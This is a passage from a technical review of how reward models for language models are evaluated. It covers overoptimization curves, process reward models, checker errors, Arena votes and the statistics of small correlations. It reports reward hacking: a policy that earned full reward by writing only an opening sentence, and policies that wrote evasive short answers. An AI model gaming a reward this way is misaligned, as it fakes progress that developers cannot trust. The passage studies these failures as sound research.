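| Reward model | MATH, pairs | MATH, peak | MBPP-Plus, pairs | MBPP-Plus, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 60.7% | 68% | 74.8% |
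| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 55.2% | 44% | 56.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 53.8% | 58% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 48.1% | 74% | 81.9% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 49.9% | 49% | 56.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 46.2% | 59% | 69.1% |
| Longer response | 50% | 34.9% | 31% | 56.8% |

All the curves for a benchmark start at the share of right answers in the pool. Judging by the lowest peaks, this was about 35% for MATH and 56% for MBPP-Plus. InternLM2-7B-Reward therefore raised the share of right answers by about 20 points in mathematics but barely raised it in coding, where it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

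On MBPP-Plus, many curves fell as k grew. The wrong programs were usually longer, so a bias towards length may explain some of the falls.

The size of the fall also depends on the policy. With responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, InternLM2-7B-Reward's average over the five benchmarks fell from a peak of 60.8% to 58.1% at k = 32. With responses from Claude 3 Haiku, it fell from 56.5% to 46.2%, which is probably close to the result of random selection. Falls of two or three points are weak evidence of overoptimization, because each average covers about 640 prompts and the peak is the highest of 32 noisy points.

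Accuracy need not fall as a reward model is used to select from more responses, at least within the range that researchers usually test. *AceMath* (2024), which introduces a family of mathematics models, reports that average accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.4% when its 72-billion-parameter reward model was used to select from 128 responses instead of 8.

Checkable answers also let us compare reward models with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. *AceMath* makes this comparison on seven benchmarks, repeatedly drawing eight candidates from a pool of 64 solutions per problem. Majority voting was right 65.0% of the time. Four general-purpose reward models from the top of the RewardBench ranking did worse, at 61.3% to 62.8%, while the 72-billion-parameter AceMath reward model reached 69.5%. The upper limit, from picking a correct candidate whenever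 there was one, was 77.2%.

### One right solution against nine wrong ones

An earlier benchmark, RewardMATH, showed how misleading it can be to test a reward model on a single pair of solutions, even when the right answer is not in dispute. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Each problem comes with one correct solution, which GPT-4o rewrote from a human one, and nine wrong solutions from various language models. A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones.

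The team later included this design among the 16 tests in its work on γ. The middle column of the table uses the same correct solutions as RewardMATH but only one wrong solution, drawn at random from a pool of models.

| Reward model | RewardBench pairs | One varied wrong solution | Nine varied wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 67.5% | 20.5% |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 50.6% | 7.0% |
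| internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 75.1% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 79.9% | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 88.9% | 59.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 10% |

ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 20.5% for two reasons. Changing the solutions removed the difference in style that had made the RewardBench pairs easy, which lowered accuracy to 67.5%. The rest of the drop comes from requiring the correct solution to score higher than all nine wrong ones. The two process reward models rose from the bottom of the table to the top once the solutions changed, even with only one wrong solution per problem.

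Language models acting as judges often did even worse. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero when they rated each solution separately, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating. By the end of 2024, two specialized reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and AceMath's largest, had improved on the early results and each reached almost 69%, although both scored slightly lower than ArmoRM on the RewardBench pairs.

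Kim and colleagues report that reward models' scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the results of policies optimized against them, while their RewardBench mathematics scores barely correlated with those results. As in the team's later tests, some of RewardMATH's agreement may come from using the same problems in the benchmark and in the policy tests.

They also repeated the stress test with proxies trained on a gold model's labels, measuring both the gold score and the share of correct answers. Proxies trained on less data peaked at smaller KL distances, and the share of correct answers collapsed too. So the gold model's own mistakes don't fully explain the falling curves in such tests.

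### Comparing reward with accuracy during training

In reinforcement learning, a checker can grade the policy's new responses at every training step. Tiwari and colleagues used such checks to test two process reward models. They used GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above the average for the same prompt, to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The reward was the process reward model's score.

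| Process reward model | Score for a whole solution | Reward during training | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Score of the last step | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Lowest score of any step | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The Qwen model scores a response by its worst step, which helps to explain why the policy ended up writing only an opening sentence. Adding a step can never raise the score and may lower it. A sentence with no mathematics contains no error, so it gets full marks.

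*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a milder form of this failure. Policies trained with process rewards learned to write short, cautious responses that gave the reward model little to penalize. They often analyzed the given conditions thoroughly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

The Skywork result is harder to interpret. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3–4% accuracy means about one solved problem. The policy may have been too weak to learn to solve these problems from any reward. Training it on the correctness of its answers would have shown how much improvement was possible. The run shows that the reward can rise enormously without real progress, but it doesn't show that a stronger policy would fail the same way.

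The Qwen model did much better in the PPO experiments by Kim and colleagues, where it produced the most accurate of the ten MetaMATH policies. Those experiments used a larger policy, easier problems, a KL penalty and the geometric mean of the step scores. Nobody has tested which of these differences prevented the collapse. A training test measures a reward model together with the way developers use it, so a failure in one setup doesn't rule out success in another.

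### Mistakes by the checker

Programs that check answers make mistakes too. A mathematics checker may reject a correct answer of 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2. *AceMath* says such tools can't entirely avoid this problem. Frick and colleagues reduced it by using a symbolic solver, which recognizes that 1¾ and 7/4 are equal. Code checkers tend instead to accept wrong programs, because a program can pass all the tests and still fail on an input they don't cover.

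If a checker rejects correct answers at random, it lowers every curve by the same proportion and leaves the ranking of reward models intact. Its mistakes matter more when it wrongly rejects the kind of answer a reward model prefers. Suppose a checker rejects half of all correct answers written in words, and a reward model prefers such answers. If every selected answer is correct but the share written in words rises from 10% to 60% as n grows, measured accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. This looks like overoptimization, although the answers are as good as before. Reading some of the responses that the reward model scored highly and the checker rejected would reveal the problem.

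A policy can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a policy that guesses is right about 25% of the time and easily passes Frick and colleagues' 10% filter. A reward model can't reliably tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one unless it can identify the correct answer itself. This may be one reason even the best reward model ordered only 59% of the GPQA pairs correctly.

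### Right answers with bad reasoning

A solution with two errors that cancel out passes a final-answer check. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that had reached the right answer. They found that a substantial share contained a faulty step, and that this share was larger for harder problems. When best-of-n sampling is judged by final answers, a process reward model that correctly marks down such a solution can score lower than one that misses the fault.

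Zhang and colleagues measured how often reward models miss faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. They used 521 such solutions from ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error in each faulty solution. In a calculation from the published results, Math-Shepherd's process reward model located the error in 14% of them and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model in 17%. Zhang and colleagues' own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located it in 56%, and the 72-billion-parameter version in 66%.

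They also trained the same base model on labels from different sources. One source was Monte Carlo estimation, which counts a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reaches the right answer. The ProcessBench score combines success at locating errors with success at recognizing error-free solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
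|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotation | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence because the models are only one point apart, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math. Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three. The more reliable finding is that best-of-8 accuracy barely separates models that differ by 16 points in finding errors.

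Selecting process reward models by their best-of-n results may also encourage developers to build models that mainly judge the final answer. In four public models, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a process reward model can locate errors as well as select right answers. A model that locates errors well can still be unsafe to optimize against. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best model of its size at locating errors, yet it gave full marks to Tiwari and colleagues' empty solutions.

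How often flawed reasoning accompanies a correct answer depends on the task. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared several models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions and almost never found a mismatch between the correctness of the answer and that of the reasoning. The paper's explanation is that these problems have so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one. This doesn't contradict the hand-checked results, which include much harder problems. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, where a guess succeeds half the time, the reasons were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's.

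### How far the results carry over

A reward model's good result on one checkable task is limited evidence about how it will do on another. Across the 13 reward models in Frick and colleagues' correctness tests, excluding the length baseline, peak performance on MATH and MBPP-Plus has a correlation of only about 0.3, calculated from the published scores. Malik and colleagues make the related point that a whole benchmark's correlation with later results depends on which tasks researchers choose for the comparison.

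The method carries over better than the scores do. Kim and colleagues' coding test predicted best-of-16 results better than existing benchmarks did, but it still used a program to decide which responses were right. They took its problems from one coding benchmark and measured the results on another, so unlike their mathematics tests, it didn't benefit from shared prompts.

Safety has no such checker. In the safety test, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses that the reward models selected and also sorted the test's own responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Any consistent mistake it made could therefore raise the correlation between the two measures. The Spearman correlation of more than 0.6 is weak evidence anyway, because with nine reward models it must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o-mini also judged only whether a response refused or complied, not whether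 a refusal was tactful or a compliant answer included a necessary warning.

People also value qualities other than correctness. In the human-vote part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, always choosing the longer response matched 61.3% of votes on English prompts. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the best reward model at recognizing correct code, matched only 59.1%. When Frick and colleagues later had users vote on policies trained with different reward models, accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than the correctness measures did.

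## How should a study test a metric against trained policies?

Those votes come from one of the few experiments in which people judged policies trained with different reward models. Frick and colleagues ran it to learn which metrics in their benchmark predict the quality of the trained policy. They measured the policies carefully, but nine reward models were too few to show reliably which metric predicts best.

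### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The experiment had five steps:

1. Choose nine popular general-purpose reward models that score well on RewardBench.
2. Draw 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
3. Have each reward model score all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, its highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The rejected response is the one at a randomly drawn rank, which is the same for every reward model.
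4. Train a copy of the Llama model with DPO on each of the nine datasets.
5. Put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Three unmodified Llama models compete alongside them.

Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. A Bradley-Terry model turned the votes into Arena scores, each with a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The last column of the table compares each reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models with the ranking from human votes.

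| Reward model | Arena score of the policy | Accuracy on human votes | Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (the starting policy) | 1178 | – | – |
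| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The best and worst of the nine policies were 44 points apart, which on the usual scale for such scores means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

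Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77. The correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.71 for accuracy on all the votes and 0.79 for accuracy on coding prompts alone.

Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the result slightly better. Frick and colleagues put the accuracies in six prompt categories on a common scale and took a value near the bottom of each reward model's six scores, which raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That explanation fits reinforcement learning better than this experiment, because the policies here were trained with DPO on responses that the reward model labeled once, before training began.

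The table's last column, which measures how well each reward model ranks whole language models, has a correlation of only −0.05 with the Arena scores. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models best, but it had the lowest accuracy, and training with it produced a policy no better than the starting one. Each language model's rank averages about 1,600 comparisons, so many mistakes about single responses cancel out, whereas in training every mistake can put the wrong response in the data. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing language models.

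RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for the benchmark to explain.

The experiment provides little evidence about metrics designed to detect overoptimization, because a policy trained with DPO on a fixed dataset does not search for responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that peak and end scores from best-of-k curves may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

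### How uncertain is a correlation from nine models?

The standard way to put an interval around a Pearson correlation r is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n independent reward models, z, the Fisher transform of the correlation r, is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z is 1.02 ± 1.96 × 0.41, or 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval for r of 0.22 to 0.95, so the metric could be a poor predictor or an excellent one.

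Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. The same calculation gives z = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.095, which puts the interval for the correlation at 0.82 to 0.91. The next table shows how the interval for an observed correlation of 0.70 narrows as the number of reward models grows.

| Reward models | 95% interval for r = 0.70 |
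|---|---|
| 6 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

Frick and colleagues needed more reward models; more votes would hardly have helped. The nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, while the limited number of votes leaves an error of about 5 points in each.

Fisher's formula assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one population. Public reward models come in families that share a developer, training data or a base model, and researchers often train dozens of variants of one recipe. If Malik and colleagues' 113 models carried as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to 0.74 to 0.94. Frick and colleagues' nine models include three pairs from the same developer. If the nine models counted as six, the interval around 0.77 would include zero.

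A few data points can also determine the result of a small study. Without the two Athene models, the correlation between accuracy on all the votes and the Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Four people worked on both the benchmark and Athene, so a replication with strong reward models from other teams would be valuable.

### The range of reward models

A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ. Suppose the relation between metric and outcome is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. If a study covers only a fraction u of the original spread in the metric, a correlation of r becomes

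r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 if the spread among the reward models is halved, and to 0.40 if it is quartered. The metric is as informative as before, but the remaining reward models are harder to tell apart.

Including very bad reward models can raise a metric's correlation with policy quality. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, nine decent reward models matched the policy's lineage and prompts. Among these nine, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality is −0.26, calculated from the published scores. Adding the three models trained on flipped preferences raises it to 0.88. A developer choosing among good reward models needs the first figure, so a study should report the correlation separately for the whole range and for the better half.

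### Pairs that share reward models

Wen and colleagues formed ninety proxy-gold pairs from ten reward models and reported a PPO correlation of 0.61. The approximate 95% confidence interval would be 0.46 to 0.73 if the pairs were treated as ninety independent observations, and −0.03 to 0.90 if they were treated as ten. The right width is probably between these two.

The pairs are dependent because each reward model appears in 18 of them, nine times as the proxy and nine times as the gold signal, so one unlucky PPO run would affect all 18. Swapping the two roles also leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the 90 pairs have only 45 separate accuracy values.

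To get a valid confidence interval for the correlation, researchers can resample the ten reward models with replacement, form all the pairs among those drawn, drop any pair that matches a model with a copy of itself, and recalculate the correlation. Resampling the pairs directly would make the interval too narrow.

### Choosing the winner after seeing the results

Frick and colleagues compared many metrics with the same nine Arena scores. They report five metrics on five benchmarks and seven metrics on seven categories of human votes, for a total of at least 74 correlations. With nine reward models, a metric unrelated to the outcome has a 0.8% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.77. With 74 such metrics, all independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one reaches it.

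The true chance is lower because the real metrics overlap heavily. Accuracy was also an obvious candidate from the start, and the problem is more serious for a metric that nobody would have chosen in advance. The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 came from trying different quantiles of the category scores, and it is tiny compared with an interval of 0.29 to 0.96.

Choosing the best checkpoint can also bias the results. Malik and colleagues do this for each reward model, across several training settings. If each checkpoint's average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest of five equally good checkpoints will score 0.5 points too high on average, and the highest of twenty 0.7 points. A reward model that has more checkpoints to choose from therefore gains an advantage, which matters because the nine decent reward models span only 1.2 points. Choosing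 the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring it on another removes this bias.

### Repeating the training run

Training the same policy twice with the same reward model can give different results because the random seed changes which prompts and responses appear at each step. Confidence intervals usually don't include this variation. *Competence-Based Evaluation* gives an example from reinforcement learning on logic problems.

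*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a bonus for answers that agree with one another. The bonus raised a consistency score by 1.8 points with one seed (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3) and by 0.2 points with another (95% interval −0.2 to 0.6). The intervals don't overlap, because they cover only the noise in the evaluation.

Averages over several benchmarks vary less across seeds than scores on a single benchmark. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs each of GRPO and a variant of PPO on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across seeds, although scores on a single benchmark moved by more than two points. The PPO averages of Malik and colleagues' nine decent reward models also have a standard deviation of 0.4. The tasks and policies differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of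 the variation among those nine policies may have been luck, which no metric can predict.

Seed noise pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + S/k))

Here V is the variance in policy quality due to the reward models, S is the variance due to seeds, and k is the number of runs per reward model. If V and S are equal, a true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.57 with one run per reward model and 0.69 with three.

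Researchers would do better to use many reward models and repeat the policy training for some of them, which is enough to estimate S, than to spend most of their compute on extra seeds. With 30 runs in total, they could train policies against 30 reward models once each or against ten reward models three times each. The expected correlation would be about 3.3 standard errors above zero in the first design and only 2.3 in the second.

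### Separate prompts for the benchmark and the outcome

Using the same prompts for the benchmark and the outcome inflates the correlation, as in Kim and colleagues' mathematics tests. Frick and colleagues avoided the worst form of this problem because Arena users wrote new prompts when they judged the policies. However, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 Arena votes as the benchmark's 16,038 pairs. Frick and colleagues kept the MMLU-Pro and MATH training prompts separate from the benchmark but don't mention doing so for the Arena prompts. If they drew the training prompts from Arena at random, roughly a third of them would also be in the benchmark.

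The benchmark, the training prompts and the votes also reflect the tastes of one website's users. Arena voters may favour certain styles. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlations for human-preference metrics fell slightly and those for correctness metrics did not change. The correlation for accuracy on all the votes fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

### Corrupted labels or public reward models?

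Researchers can make a varied set of reward models by corrupting training labels, as Wen and colleagues did, or use models that others have released, but the two approaches are suited to different questions.

Researchers can corrupt training labels to produce reward models that share a base model, a training recipe and a score scale, and differ only in their errors. They can make as many of these models as their compute allows and cover any range of quality. But flipping labels at random produces errors without a pattern, so a test with such models favours accuracy over metrics designed to detect rare or systematic faults.

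Public reward models have the faults that developers face in practice, but they differ in many ways at once, so a correlation can't show which difference mattered. They also cover a narrower range of quality, because teams rarely release their failures. Some developers may have tuned their models to a well-known benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect this kind of tuning explains why scores on the first RewardBench and on RewardBench 2 agreed less for outside models than for their own.

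A third option is to plant realistic faults. For instance, researchers could flip labels only where the chosen response is shorter, which would teach the reward model to favor longer responses. They could adjust the number of flips so that this model has the same accuracy as one trained on random flips. A metric that correctly predicts which model will produce the worse policy would then provide information that accuracy doesn't.

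Where accuracies differ, a partial correlation serves the same purpose. Let m be the metric, a the accuracy and y the quality of the policy. The correlation between m and y with accuracy held constant is

(r_my − r_ma × r_ay) / √((1 − r_ma²) × (1 − r_ay²))

Suppose a new metric and accuracy each have a correlation of 0.80 with policy quality and 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between the new metric and policy quality, controlling for accuracy, is 0.31, so the new metric adds only a little to what accuracy already predicts.

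### Have newer studies done better?

Two 2026 benchmarks include a check against optimized outputs, which the first RewardBench lacked, but their statistical evidence is no stronger than that of Frick and colleagues.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of the user's needs. A language model wrote the chosen response to meet those needs and the rejected one to ignore them. Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to select among 16 responses from a small Qwen policy and to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the results against the users' lists.

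Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The least accurate reward model, internlm2-1.8b, scored close to chance on the benchmark, yet its policy ranked second under both methods.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless call the benchmark a faithful predictor, partly because of an NDCG of 0.93 for PPO. The benchmark ranked the best reward model first, but under their formula, doing that and ordering the other five at random would give 0.94 on average. A completely random order averages 0.70, which is about what the two older benchmarks in their comparison scored.

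They also describe the rankings as statistically robust because each reward model's accuracy has an interval of about three points either way. Those intervals account for the number of questions, but not for the use of only six reward models or the possibility that another PPO run might have gone differently. The PPO results look unstable: the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society, where the untrained policy scored 0.12 and 0.14. Training used no KL penalty, which may be why some policies' scores fell so far.

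Ma and colleagues also evaluated the policies on their own benchmark's questions and lists of needs. This gives their benchmark an advantage over the two older ones, which use different questions.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models for counseling conversations that run over six sessions. The chosen response is what the counselor said in the source material, and the rejected responses contain subtle mistakes, such as judging the client. The researchers tested the benchmark with best-of-16 sampling from four policies on held-out prompts, but did not train any policies.

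The benchmark's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the results (p = 0.036), against 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p = 0.067). The p-values correspond to nine reward models, which is also the number of models on the benchmark's leaderboard that give scores. Eight of the nine on the leaderboard come from two families. With so few models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can account for the whole difference between the correlations. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.07 to 0.93 for the benchmark and −0.05 to 0.91 for RewardBench 2.

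The outcome measure is also closely related to the benchmark's own labels. The benchmark treats the counselor's reply as the preferred one, and the outcome measure scores each selected response by its similarity to that reply, using a language model's representation of the words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is superficial and doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

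Small samples weaken other recent results too. *R-Align* reports correlations of 0.95 for fidelity and 0.37 for accuracy, but it tested only seven reward models, so the 95% confidence intervals are 0.68 to 0.99 and −0.53 to 0.88.

Shang and colleagues have the strongest design of the 2026 studies. They repeat runs to reduce seed noise, and they use four starting policies to check whether a result depends on the starting policy. But even with 13 reward models, the confidence intervals are wide. The highest of their four correlations between accuracy and improvement is 0.34, with an approximate interval of −0.26 to 0.75.

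### A protocol

A study that avoids these problems could proceed as follows.

1. **Reward models.** Use at least 30. Half could be public models from ten or more families, and half could be new ones with planted faults, including groups with matched accuracy. Include a few bad models, but analyze the better half separately.
2. **Policies.** Train two starting policies from different lineages, so that a reward model's match with the policy can vary.
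3. **Algorithm.** Use the algorithm that the metric is meant to inform. A metric for overoptimization needs reinforcement learning that continues well past the point where the gold score usually peaks. Fix the KL penalty, number of steps and score scaling in advance, or give every reward model the same number of settings to try.
4. **Seeds.** Train once for each combination of reward model and policy. For ten of the reward models, add two more runs on one policy to estimate the seed noise.
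5. **Outcome.** Judge the policies on prompts that appear in neither the benchmark nor the training data. Use a gold signal that did not label the benchmark, and check a sample of its verdicts on the trained policies' responses against human judgments. Record the gold score at several fixed steps as well as at the end.
6. **Metric.** Name one main metric and one outcome before training starts, with pairwise accuracy as the baseline to beat. Researchers who want to explore many metrics can choose the best on half of the reward model families and test it on the other half.
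7. **Uncertainty.** Resample whole families of reward models, along with the test prompts, and recalculate everything each time. Report an interval for the difference between the metric's correlation and accuracy's, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one metric is reliably better.
8. **Cost of a wrong choice.** Report how much gold score a developer would lose by picking the reward model that the metric ranks first. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, choosing by accuracy would have lost nothing, while choosing by the ranking of 20 language models would have lost 43 Arena points.
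9. **Data.** Publish every reward model's metric values and every run's results, including failed runs, so that others can test new metrics without repeating the training.

This plan needs 80 training runs. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter policy took two days on 16 data-centre graphics processors, or 768 processor-hours. At that rate, the 80 runs would take about 61,000 processor-hours, slightly more than the 55,000 that their whole project used. Training smaller policies would take much less computing time, but the researchers would then have to repeat some runs at full size to check that the results carry over.
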